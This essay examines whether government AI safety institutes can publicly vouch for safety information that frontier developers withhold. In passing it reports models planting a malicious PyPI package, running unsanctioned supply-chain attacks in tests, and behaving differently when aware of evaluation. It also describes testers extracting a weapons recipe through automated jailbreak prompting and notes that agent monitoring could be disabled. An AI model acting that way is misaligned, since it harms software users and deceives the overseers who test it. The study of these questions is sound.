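# Government AI safety institutes as public attesters of withheld developer information

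## The two institutes and the information developers withhold

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States each set one up in 2023, and several other countries have followed. The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although it took a longer name in autumn 2026. Both test models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, often before public release.

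Frontier developers publish a good deal about their models, but not everything they know. Withheld information is safety-relevant material that a developer holds but redacts, summarises or leaves out of its public documents. The public cannot check this material, but staff at the two institutes see some of it.

### What developers publish and what they leave out

A frontier developer normally releases a model with a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the older term "model card" often means the same thing in practice. Some developers publish more than a system card. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Risk Report, an assessment of how far its AI systems as a whole pose catastrophic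 risks. A new edition appears every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Length is no guarantee of completeness. The table of contents of the February report lists one appendix simply as redacted.

Developers withhold test questions about weapons. A useful test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to ask about real steps in the process, so the questions and their correct answers amount to a partial guide. Developers also withhold details of their safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for how to write system cards, recommends publishing a system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards, but restricting red-team prompts (inputs used to try to make the system fail), filter thresholds and bypass recipes to trusted channels.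 An attacker who knew the threshold at which a filter blocks a message could adjust a request to fall just short of it.

Developers also withhold details of unfixed flaws. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring of AI agents did not cover all of their use and that there were simple ways to disable it. It described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. The cybersecurity blog rud.is (2026) called this "a reasonable call but still a notable extra gap in transparency".

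Much less is public about training methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that policymakers and the public have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and that they know least about models that companies run only internally.

Full transcripts, which are complete records of what a model wrote and did during a test or an incident, usually stay inside the company too, with some exceptions. Anthropic released the transcript of an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to plant a harmful package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most add-on software for the programming language Python. The model had repeatedly stated in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the evidence to the contrary was clear and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing it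 was not in a simulation. This conclusion is an interpretation that readers can dispute using the transcript, whereas with only a summary they would have to take it on trust.

### Why developers withhold information

Developers openly give two reasons for withholding information. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because of its hacking ability, Anthropic said it had redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse. It also redacted text that Anthropic itself judged would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit".

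The argument that disclosure is dangerous is strong for a working method of attack and weaker for a general account of how a company tests its models. *Blueprints of Trust* compares disclosure to open-source software, where early critics feared that publishing code would help attackers, but openness instead led people to find and fix flaws faster. The comparison works best for flaws that a developer can fix quickly, and less well for a hole in a monitoring system that will take months to close.

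Commercial value is harder for an outsider to assess. A training method may have cost a great deal to discover, and a rival could copy it from a few paragraphs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that trade secrets can conflict with transparency, but it expresses a strong belief that the industry is not at the Pareto frontier, meaning that companies could disclose more without giving up anything else of value. It adds that companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use.

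Anthropic's notice omits one reason for withholding information, embarrassment, which few companies would put in writing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards or weak internal practices. Developers also have a legal reason for reluctance, since a documented risk can later look like negligence.

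But a single item can fall under all of these headings. If a developer published a stress test that found a hole in a filter, attackers would learn where the hole is, competitors would learn how the filter works, and customers would learn that the filter failed.

An incident missing from Anthropic's August 2026 report illustrates the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Anthropic printed the resulting review, which the model produced in 24 minutes. One criticism was that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about model alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend, when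 it could have included an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without the incident.

A reader can't tell from the redaction whether the reason for it was innocent. Even an outline of the incident might have helped attackers or exposed how Anthropic trains its models, or the incident may just have looked bad.

Some evidence counts against embarrassment as the reason for withholding. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on about 133 million exchanges between its models and roughly 50,000 contractors. A company trying to hide its failures would be unlikely to volunteer this. But disclosing one failure does not show how bad the undisclosed ones are. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), was moderately reassured "if we presume they are not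 silently omitting the worst of it", a presumption that no outsider can test from the public text. The model's review does not settle the matter either, because a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's account of Claude models, a conflict of interest acknowledged in the review.

An outsider who has read the unredacted text is better placed to assess what a developer withholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received the unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions as well as the argument, and METR judged that Anthropic's report generally represented its evidence clearly. A government institute could in principle do the same, with public money and access to national-security expertise that a nonprofit lacks.

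### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

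The institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for most of its history. In July 2026 the prime minister split up that department's functions, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

UK AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. Its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives its total government funding as £360 million and describes the institute as one of the largest and best-funded efforts of its kind in the world.

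CAISI is much smaller. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, from a $10 million congressional appropriation and part of a loan from a federal technology fund. The British budget is nearly six times as large at 2026 exchange rates. IFP, which wants Congress to spend more, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. It also puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for about forty such employees, with nothing left for computing.

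Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, MeriTalk reported. Its mission focuses more on commerce and national security than the British institute's does. NIST's current description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. Its tasks include unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign AI systems.

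Neither institute is a regulator. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. The British founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations will not designate any system as safe, and that it will not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Neither body therefore approves models as a medicines agency approves drugs, and government testing mentioned in a developer's system card does not amount to a licence.

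### What the institutes test

A capability test measures what a model can do when a competent person tries to get the most out of it. UK AISI, for example, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and it records how far each model gets. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to finish one of its multi-step attack simulations. Finishing shows that a model has the ability, but failing is less informative because the result depends on how much effort the tester allows. The institute found that raising an AI agent's compute limit changed its measured capability.

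A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get harmful help from a model whose developer has tried to prevent it. The New York Times watched four UK AISI staff ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually obtained a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. On another occasion the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so readers learn very little from being told only that testers broke the safeguards. It is more useful to know how much time and skill the attack took, and whether the same method works on many harmful requests or only one.

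An alignment test measures what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. The tester sets up a realistic task with some opportunity to misbehave and counts how often the model takes it. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. A particular weakness of these tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

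All three kinds of test produce useful new evidence about a model, but they do not automatically confirm what a developer has withheld. An institute could carefully measure a model's hacking ability and still know nothing about a redacted incident inside the company, or about a monitoring flaw that the company described only in its unredacted report. To attest to either, its staff would have to read the withheld material or test the relevant system. UK AISI has done some testing of this kind, with a team that attacks frontier AI companies' internal monitors to see whether they hold up.

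In 2023 British ministers observed that most tests of the most advanced AI systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results. They suggested that the new institute "could act as a trusted intermediary" for sensitive information. Passing information between companies and officials is a smaller task than assuring the public that a claim is true. Can a government tester that has seen the withheld material vouch for it to people who have not?

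## What it means to attest to something the public cannot see

An attestation is a public statement by a party that has seen withheld information, saying whether a claim about that information is true. Its conclusion can go against the developer, such as "the redacted pages do not support this claim." A report that only ministers read is not an attestation, because it is not public. A comment from a body that has read only the system card is not one, because the body has seen no withheld information. A body that announces it has "reviewed" a developer's files without giving a conclusion has not attested to anything.

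METR's public verdict on the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report fits the definition.

### How attestation differs from testing, auditing and certifying

Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, but doesn't publish the test results behind that figure. An institute attests only if it examines the unpublished results and says in public whether they support the figure. If it sends the filter a thousand requests of its own and counts how many get through, that is an evaluation. If it checks the developer's testing records against a written standard for such tests, that is an audit. Certification goes further by granting the filter a status, such as "approved", on which customers might rely. A note telling the developer or a minister that the filter misses requests in certain languages is private advice.

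An attestation can be true and still mislead. The developer's tests might show 99%, but with requests so crude that no competent attacker would send them. An institute that confirmed the figure without disclosing how crude the requests were would give its readers false confidence.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, defines third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety or security by an organisation other than its developer. It distinguishes this from conformity assessment, which checks whether a deployed system meets the requirements of its sector. The paper also cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which says that outside assessors confirm that a developer's own evaluations were sound, test its claims with independent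 methods, and add skills or staff that it lacks. Confirming the developer's evaluations comes closest to attestation. But an assessor can do all of this and report only to the developer, in which case the public learns nothing.

### The argument for relying on an institute

The case for believing an institute about withheld information has five premises:

1. The institute saw the material that bears on the claim.
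2. Its staff can judge that material.
3. It is free to report what they found.
4. It has no strong motive to mislead.
5. Its statement is specific enough to be wrong.

If all five premises hold, a reader has good reason to accept the claim without seeing the evidence. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another, since even honest, expert staff cannot usefully attest to an incident if they never received the file on it. Small doubts also add up. If each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 59%. The developer's claim may still be true when a premise fails, but the institute's word is then a much weaker reason to believe it.

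Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send the model queries and see only its outputs. White-box access extends to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and its development documents. Grey-box access lies in between. They had evaluation companies and independent researchers in mind, but the same levels apply to a government tester. Black-box access is enough to attack a filter, but not to confirm a redacted account of an incident. The main objection to the premise about access is that developers choose what to hand over, so an institute may not know what is missing.

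Governments have some expertise that few outsiders can match, particularly on weapons and hacking. But the methods for testing advanced AI are so immature that even experts can misread a result.

An institute may also know the answer readers need but be unable to give it because of a confidentiality agreement, a secrecy law or a developer's objection.

An institute has one clear advantage over a developer in motive, because it has no models to sell. However, both institutes belong to governments that want their AI industries to prosper, and both need developers' goodwill to keep receiving unreleased models.

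Almost no later discovery could contradict a vague attestation such as "we are confident in the developer's approach". A specific one, such as "the redacted section describes no case of a model leaving its test environment", would be proved false if the section turned out to describe such a case. But the more exactly an institute describes what it has confirmed, the more of the withheld information it reveals, so it has a reason to stay vague. Even a precise statement puts pressure on the institute to be accurate only if someone might eventually catch an error, through a leak, a later publication or a second body with the same access.

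### What the institutes say about their own role

In its founding paper for UK AISI, the UK government wrote that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems", which sounds close to a promise of attestation. Three months later, the institute described a more limited role, calling itself an independent evaluator that provides "a secondary check" (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information, and it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It gave its feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy".

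The institute also repeated that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. In *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, an article for the trade association techUK, Buckley (2024) paraphrased this as a refusal to issue "stamps for a 'safe' or 'unsafe' system".

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Safety Institute judged the science of evaluation "too nascent" for certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. But it also listed an "independent source of verification of claims made by companies" among the benefits of outside evaluation, and argued that this supports public confidence.

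A body that refuses to certify AI systems can still attest to claims about them. Certification judges a whole system and needs an agreed standard of safety, which does not yet exist, while attestation needs only a claim and the material behind it. For example, UK AISI could decline to call a model safe and still confirm that a developer's summary of an incident matches the full transcript.

The refusal to give warranties is more awkward, because an attestation has value when the speaker takes responsibility for it, and the institute accepts no responsibility for accuracy. But the disclaimer was attached to the institute's feedback, and it reads like ordinary protection against legal claims from developers who act on the advice. People can sincerely assert something and still refuse to pay damages if it proves false. The institute would still risk its reputation, at least where errors come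 to light.

An institute that chooses which results to publish could release the reassuring ones and withhold the alarming ones without publishing anything false. Its silence about a model also becomes hard to interpret.

The remit of the American centre, CAISI, is less focused on confirming developers' claims to the public. The part that Hurel and colleagues quote concerns "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" arising from adversaries' AI systems. CAISI also tests American models under voluntary agreements, but the quoted passage does not commit it to telling the public whether an American developer's claims are true.

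### Applying the definition to three common statements

If a developer writes in a system card that "the institute tested our model", that is not an attestation, because the statement comes from the developer and contains no finding. Readers also cannot tell how thorough the testing was, because "tested" could mean any of the three levels described in the AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons*. Light testing is automated and takes a few days, standard testing adds manual work and takes one or two weeks, and elevated testing includes full expert red-teaming and can take several weeks. If the institute published the outcome itself, readers would at least have its word as well as the developer's.

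A published score, such as how far a model got in UK AISI's simulated network attack, is an evaluation result, not an attestation. It can still disprove a developer's claim without anyone reading the company's files, for example if the company had said its model could not carry out a multi-step attack and the institute then watched the model finish one.

Readers have to take even a score partly on trust, because the institute keeps details of its methods confidential and outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model. The institute also warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. For a score to become an attestation, the institute would also have to say something about the withheld evidence, for example that the developer's unpublished tests had given a similar result.

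When an institute says "We found flaws and they were fixed", it makes two claims, and the first is stronger than the second. The testers know firsthand that they broke the safeguards. They can know that the repair worked only if they tested again; otherwise they are repeating what the developer told them. The statement is an attestation at least to the flaws, but a weak one, because UK AISI has found flaws in every leading model so far. "Fixed" might mean that the developer blocked the exact prompts the testers used, or that it defeated the whole method of attack. "We repeated the attack for 40 hours after the change and it failed every time" would be far more informative, without giving attackers instructions.

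### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

In a more consequential case, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had reported new findings that weaken some of the encryption now in use. It gave no details. The NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA still urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers.

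The warning was confusing because Anthropic had published research two days earlier describing a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. It was unclear whether the NSA was referring to the same attack.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "there has been a discovery" and that it was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said it concerned algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published work. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who had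 made it were "for NSA".

This statement was public and definite, but it is less clear how much of the withheld information the NCSC had seen. A classified briefing is enough to support the claim that a discovery exists. To call the discovery valid, somebody has to have checked the mathematics, and in Martin's account Whitehouse does not say whether British cryptographers had done so or had accepted the NSA's judgement. The NCSC was therefore attesting that the discovery existed, but may only have been repeating the NSA's judgement that it was correct.

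Whitehouse also risked being wrong. If the companies ever publish the method, other cryptographers may find that it fails, or that it works only against the new standards. His assurance that there was "no immediate threat" is harder to test because he gave no date or cost.

Outside experts still had little information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, listed three plausible explanations. Someone might have found a new way to attack the mathematical problems behind today's encryption, which would be fairly serious if it ran efficiently on ordinary computers. Someone might instead have found a more efficient quantum attack on the same problems, or an advance in quantum error correction that would let a smaller quantum computer carry out such an attack. No public evidence favoured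 any of the three. Postlethwaite could only infer from the tone of the official statements that people with full information still considered post-quantum cryptography robust.

In their own statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. The claim about the mathematics counts against the error-correction explanation, which would involve better quantum machines rather than a new mathematical weakness. The companies withheld their methods. Their account agrees with Whitehouse's but does not independently confirm it, because they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

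Readers could judge what experts said about the lattice research much more easily. Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) two weeks before publishing them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) names the standards that the new attack targets, reports that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, and warns that it will probably improve. Any cryptographer can check those judgements against the published mathematics.

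The NCSC also commented on the lattice research, advising organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). When an agency's checkable statements hold up, the public has some reason to trust the statements that outsiders cannot check. That reason is limited, because agreeing with published mathematics does not show that an agency would contradict a company or an ally.

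The agencies had reason both to stress the threat and to play it down. They wanted organisations to replace old encryption faster, and a new threat helped them make that case. The NSA issued its advice about a month before a 1 January deadline in its own programme (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NCSC called for urgent action in line with its existing timelines, and Whitehouse said that British deadlines "aren't optional". But officials also had reason to prevent a panic. Whitehouse told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, and the NCSC left its 2030 target for the highest-priority systems unchanged.

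In Britain, the NCSC rather than UK AISI confirmed the discovery. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report, which The Next Web had not verified, that the companies began private talks with the NSA and CAISI in the summer. If so, CAISI was discussing the companies' progress on code-breaking mathematics months before the NSA told the public about any discoveries.

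## What the institutes are given, and on what terms

An institute can attest only to what it has seen. Neither institute can compel a developer to hand anything over, so they get a company's internal information only by agreement. Testers can receive six main kinds of access, from the public product to the model's weights, and each lets them check different claims.

### Six levels of access

The shallowest level of access is the public interface, the chat window or API that customers use. Testers can use this black-box access to check how a released product behaves, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request. Hurel and colleagues point out that testers can try only a limited number of prompts, that their choice of prompts biases the result, and that they may misjudge why a model gave a particular answer if they don't know its design. Both institutes can test released products this way,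 but journalists can too, so the resulting findings are not attestations.

Access to a near-final model lets a tester measure its capabilities before the public gets it and compare the results with the developer's own scores. Both institutes had this access when they tested unreleased models together in 2024, and CAISI has since evaluated other unreleased models. But pre-release testing is usually done on a development checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that the developer has not finished. If the developer then trains the model further or adjusts its filters, the results apply to a version that the public will never use. An institute can reduce this problem by naming the version it tested and by testing again after release, which CAISI's agreements allow.

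When a model refuses a request, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability to fulfill it or the safeguards are blocking it. A developer can settle the question by supplying a version with safeguards reduced or removed. If that version completes 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and the protected version completes two, the model has the ability and the safeguards provide nearly all the protection. If both versions complete two, a failure of the safeguards matters much less. In accounts published in September 2025, OpenAI described giving such versions to UK AISI, and Anthropic described giving them to both institutes. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving such versions to independent evaluators where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that the code does not define appropriate access.

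Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and products often show users only a summary. The raw text can reveal that a model suspected a test or considered deceiving the user, even when the final answer gives no sign of either. It is imperfect evidence because it may omit what actually determined the answer. *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the monitoring of written reasoning as a joint research topic, building on work the two did in 2025. This shows that they cooperate on the method, but not that the institute could read the raw reasoning of every Google model it tested. Press accounts of CAISI's agreements do not mention reasoning.

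Internal documents on safeguards matter most for attestation. A tester who can read how a filter works, where the developer set its threshold and the results of the developer's own tests can compare a public summary with the evidence behind it. Access to these documents also varies. In Hurel and colleagues' scheme, a grey-box tester gets detailed documentation on safety measures and evaluation results, while a white-box tester also gets the reasons for design choices, internal findings and the security architecture. A grey-box tester could confirm that a system card matches the developer's write-up, but would need white-box access to find out that the write-up left out an awkward internal finding.

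Documents are limited too, because they record only what the developer looked for. An institute that reads the developer's test results and also attacks the filter has much better grounds for a statement than one that does either alone. In the September 2025 accounts, OpenAI shared non-public details of its safeguards with UK AISI, and Anthropic shared internal documentation with both institutes, while the institutes' staff tried to break the systems. Those accounts concern safeguards, not incident files or the redacted pages of a risk report.

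The deepest level of access is to the model's weights. A tester who holds a copy can run the model without the developer watching, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, examine its internal calculations, and be certain that nobody has changed it between tests. There is no known public record of either institute holding the weights of a closed model, meaning one that the developer keeps under its own control. CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but anyone can download DeepSeek's open models.

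For most of these levels, the evidence that an institute had access comes from the developer's own account. Such accounts are probably accurate, since an institute could contradict a false one, but they describe only the occasions a company chose to publicise. They do not show what the company offered the next time, or what it refused.

### Why deeper access is riskier

Hurel and colleagues present the security case against deep access in a matrix that rates how much each kind of access would help an attack. They developed it with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, through three online workshops in late 2025 and individual consultations. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The table gives part of the matrix, with a dash where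 they gave no rating.

| What the tester can do | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| See evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

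Even simple prompting carries some risk of theft, because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this with its models. Stealing the weights is worse, because the thief then has the model itself, can strip out its safeguards, and can keep using it after the developer finds out.

Sharing a model with trusted people has already led to a leak. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame a combination of human error, technical error and inadequate protection.

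The ratings are only indicative, and the paper does not cover government regulators. An institute with security-vetted staff and government networks may be safer than a small company, but it may also be a more attractive target for foreign spies, particularly if it holds several companies' secrets.

The last row of the table, access to a developer's test results, matters most for attestation. Reading these results creates no direct risk of model theft, and the paper ranks this kind of access among the least dangerous. The main danger is that sensitive findings leak by accident, so the results still need careful protection. An institute checking a redacted account of an incident, or the figures behind a claim about a filter, would need this kind of access but not the weights. The risk of theft, though a good reason to keep weights inside the company, is therefore a poor reason to withhold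 test results from a government tester.

Some of the proposed protections would also make an attestation harder to check later. Hurel and colleagues recommend work environments from which testers cannot export anything, login credentials that expire automatically, and contracts that require testers to destroy data. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but if an institute destroys its transcripts, a later inquiry may be unable to establish whether its public statement was accurate. The contracts would also require testers to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours, but the recommended terms include no equivalent duty to tell the public.

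### The American agreements

In August 2024, the American institute announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing. They are memoranda of understanding, signed statements of how two parties will cooperate, and courts usually cannot enforce them.

In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the new agreements let the government evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. A spokesperson said at the time that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs". CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and President Trump's AI Action Plan.

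The public knows about these agreements mainly through announcements and press reports. Neither Axios nor MeriTalk gives the confidentiality terms or says whether a developer may review, delay or cut what CAISI writes (publication review). Outsiders also can't tell whether the renegotiation changed the rules on publishing results or only the list of priorities.

According to MeriTalk, CAISI's press release said the collaborations support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities". An institute could meet all these aims without publishing anything. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, said the agreements would help it expand its work "in the public interest", but a private warning that leads a company to fix a flaw is also in the public interest. The announcement is therefore good evidence that CAISI tests unreleased models but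 weak evidence that it has committed to reporting on them publicly.

CAISI's published tasks cover unclassified evaluations. The main public source on classified testing is the executive order Trump signed a month after these agreements, and it gives the NSA the leading role.

### The British memoranda

Britain has been more open about its agreements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent department, published the texts of several on the government website. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) appeared in February, one with OpenAI in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December.

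As their titles suggest, these documents cover much more than testing. The Anthropic text opens with AI's potential to change how governments operate and drive economic growth. The Google DeepMind text sets out a "shared intent" to deliver the government's plan for using AI and to prepare the country for its effects. Both are statements of partnership, not testing contracts, between a government that wants investment and companies that want customers.

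DSIT (2025) described the Google DeepMind memorandum in a press notice as voluntary, not legally binding and "without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase leaves room for separate binding contracts, such as nondisclosure agreements, whose terms would take priority over the published text. DSIT did not say in the notice whether any exist. Readers therefore cannot determine from a published memorandum alone what UK AISI staff may say about a model they have tested. Documents of this kind also could not prevent the hold on British access in 2026.

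UK AISI signed a narrower research memorandum with Google DeepMind on the same occasion. The institute's announcement does mention publication, promising "shared access to data and ideas, joint publications" and dedicated work between the two teams. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement, describes the agreement as focused on foundational security and safety research.

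Joint publication is normal in science and may give outsiders methods they can check. It is less suitable for attestation. A joint paper needs the agreement of the company's own researchers, so it can't easily reach a conclusion the company rejects. UK AISI can still publish separately, but an institute that both writes papers with a developer and judges its claims has an incentive to avoid damaging that relationship.

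### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a second route for pre-release testing in the United States. The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build two things within 60 days, in consultation with other officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

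The order calls for a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The agencies must also choose a threshold, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but this part of the order does not require them to publish the assessments.

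The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer asks the government whether its new model is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order's 30-day period runs before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. Some press reports instead describe it as a review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a two-day test would comply. Under the order, this section cannot be used to create any mandatory licence.

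The government's access is subject to "appropriate" confidentiality, cybersecurity and nondisclosure requirements. These terms protect developers, and few companies would hand over an unreleased model without them. But they also mean that anyone who tests a model through this route does not, by default, disclose what they find. The NSA has the expertise to judge a model's hacking ability and could easily meet the premises about access and competence. It is much less likely to meet the premise about freedom to report.

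The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. This would guard against technical mistakes but do less for public trust, because the centres work for the agencies whose judgements they would review, and their assessments could stay classified too.

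The administration was reviewing models before the framework existed. In June it asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to a source, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July.

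That episode supports the Center for American Progress' argument, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Even if officials can hold a model back informally, the model's eventual release does not show that they found it acceptable. The government published no findings, and officials may have allowed the release because they were satisfied with the list of partners or worried about Chinese competition.

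### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

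Companies were better informed, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft and the White House met them on 4 August, along with Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The review covers only closed models (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026), so developers whose models anyone can download are exempt.

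By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain the text. It had requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme, and it filed the lawsuit on 1 September. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release their products. The government soon produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

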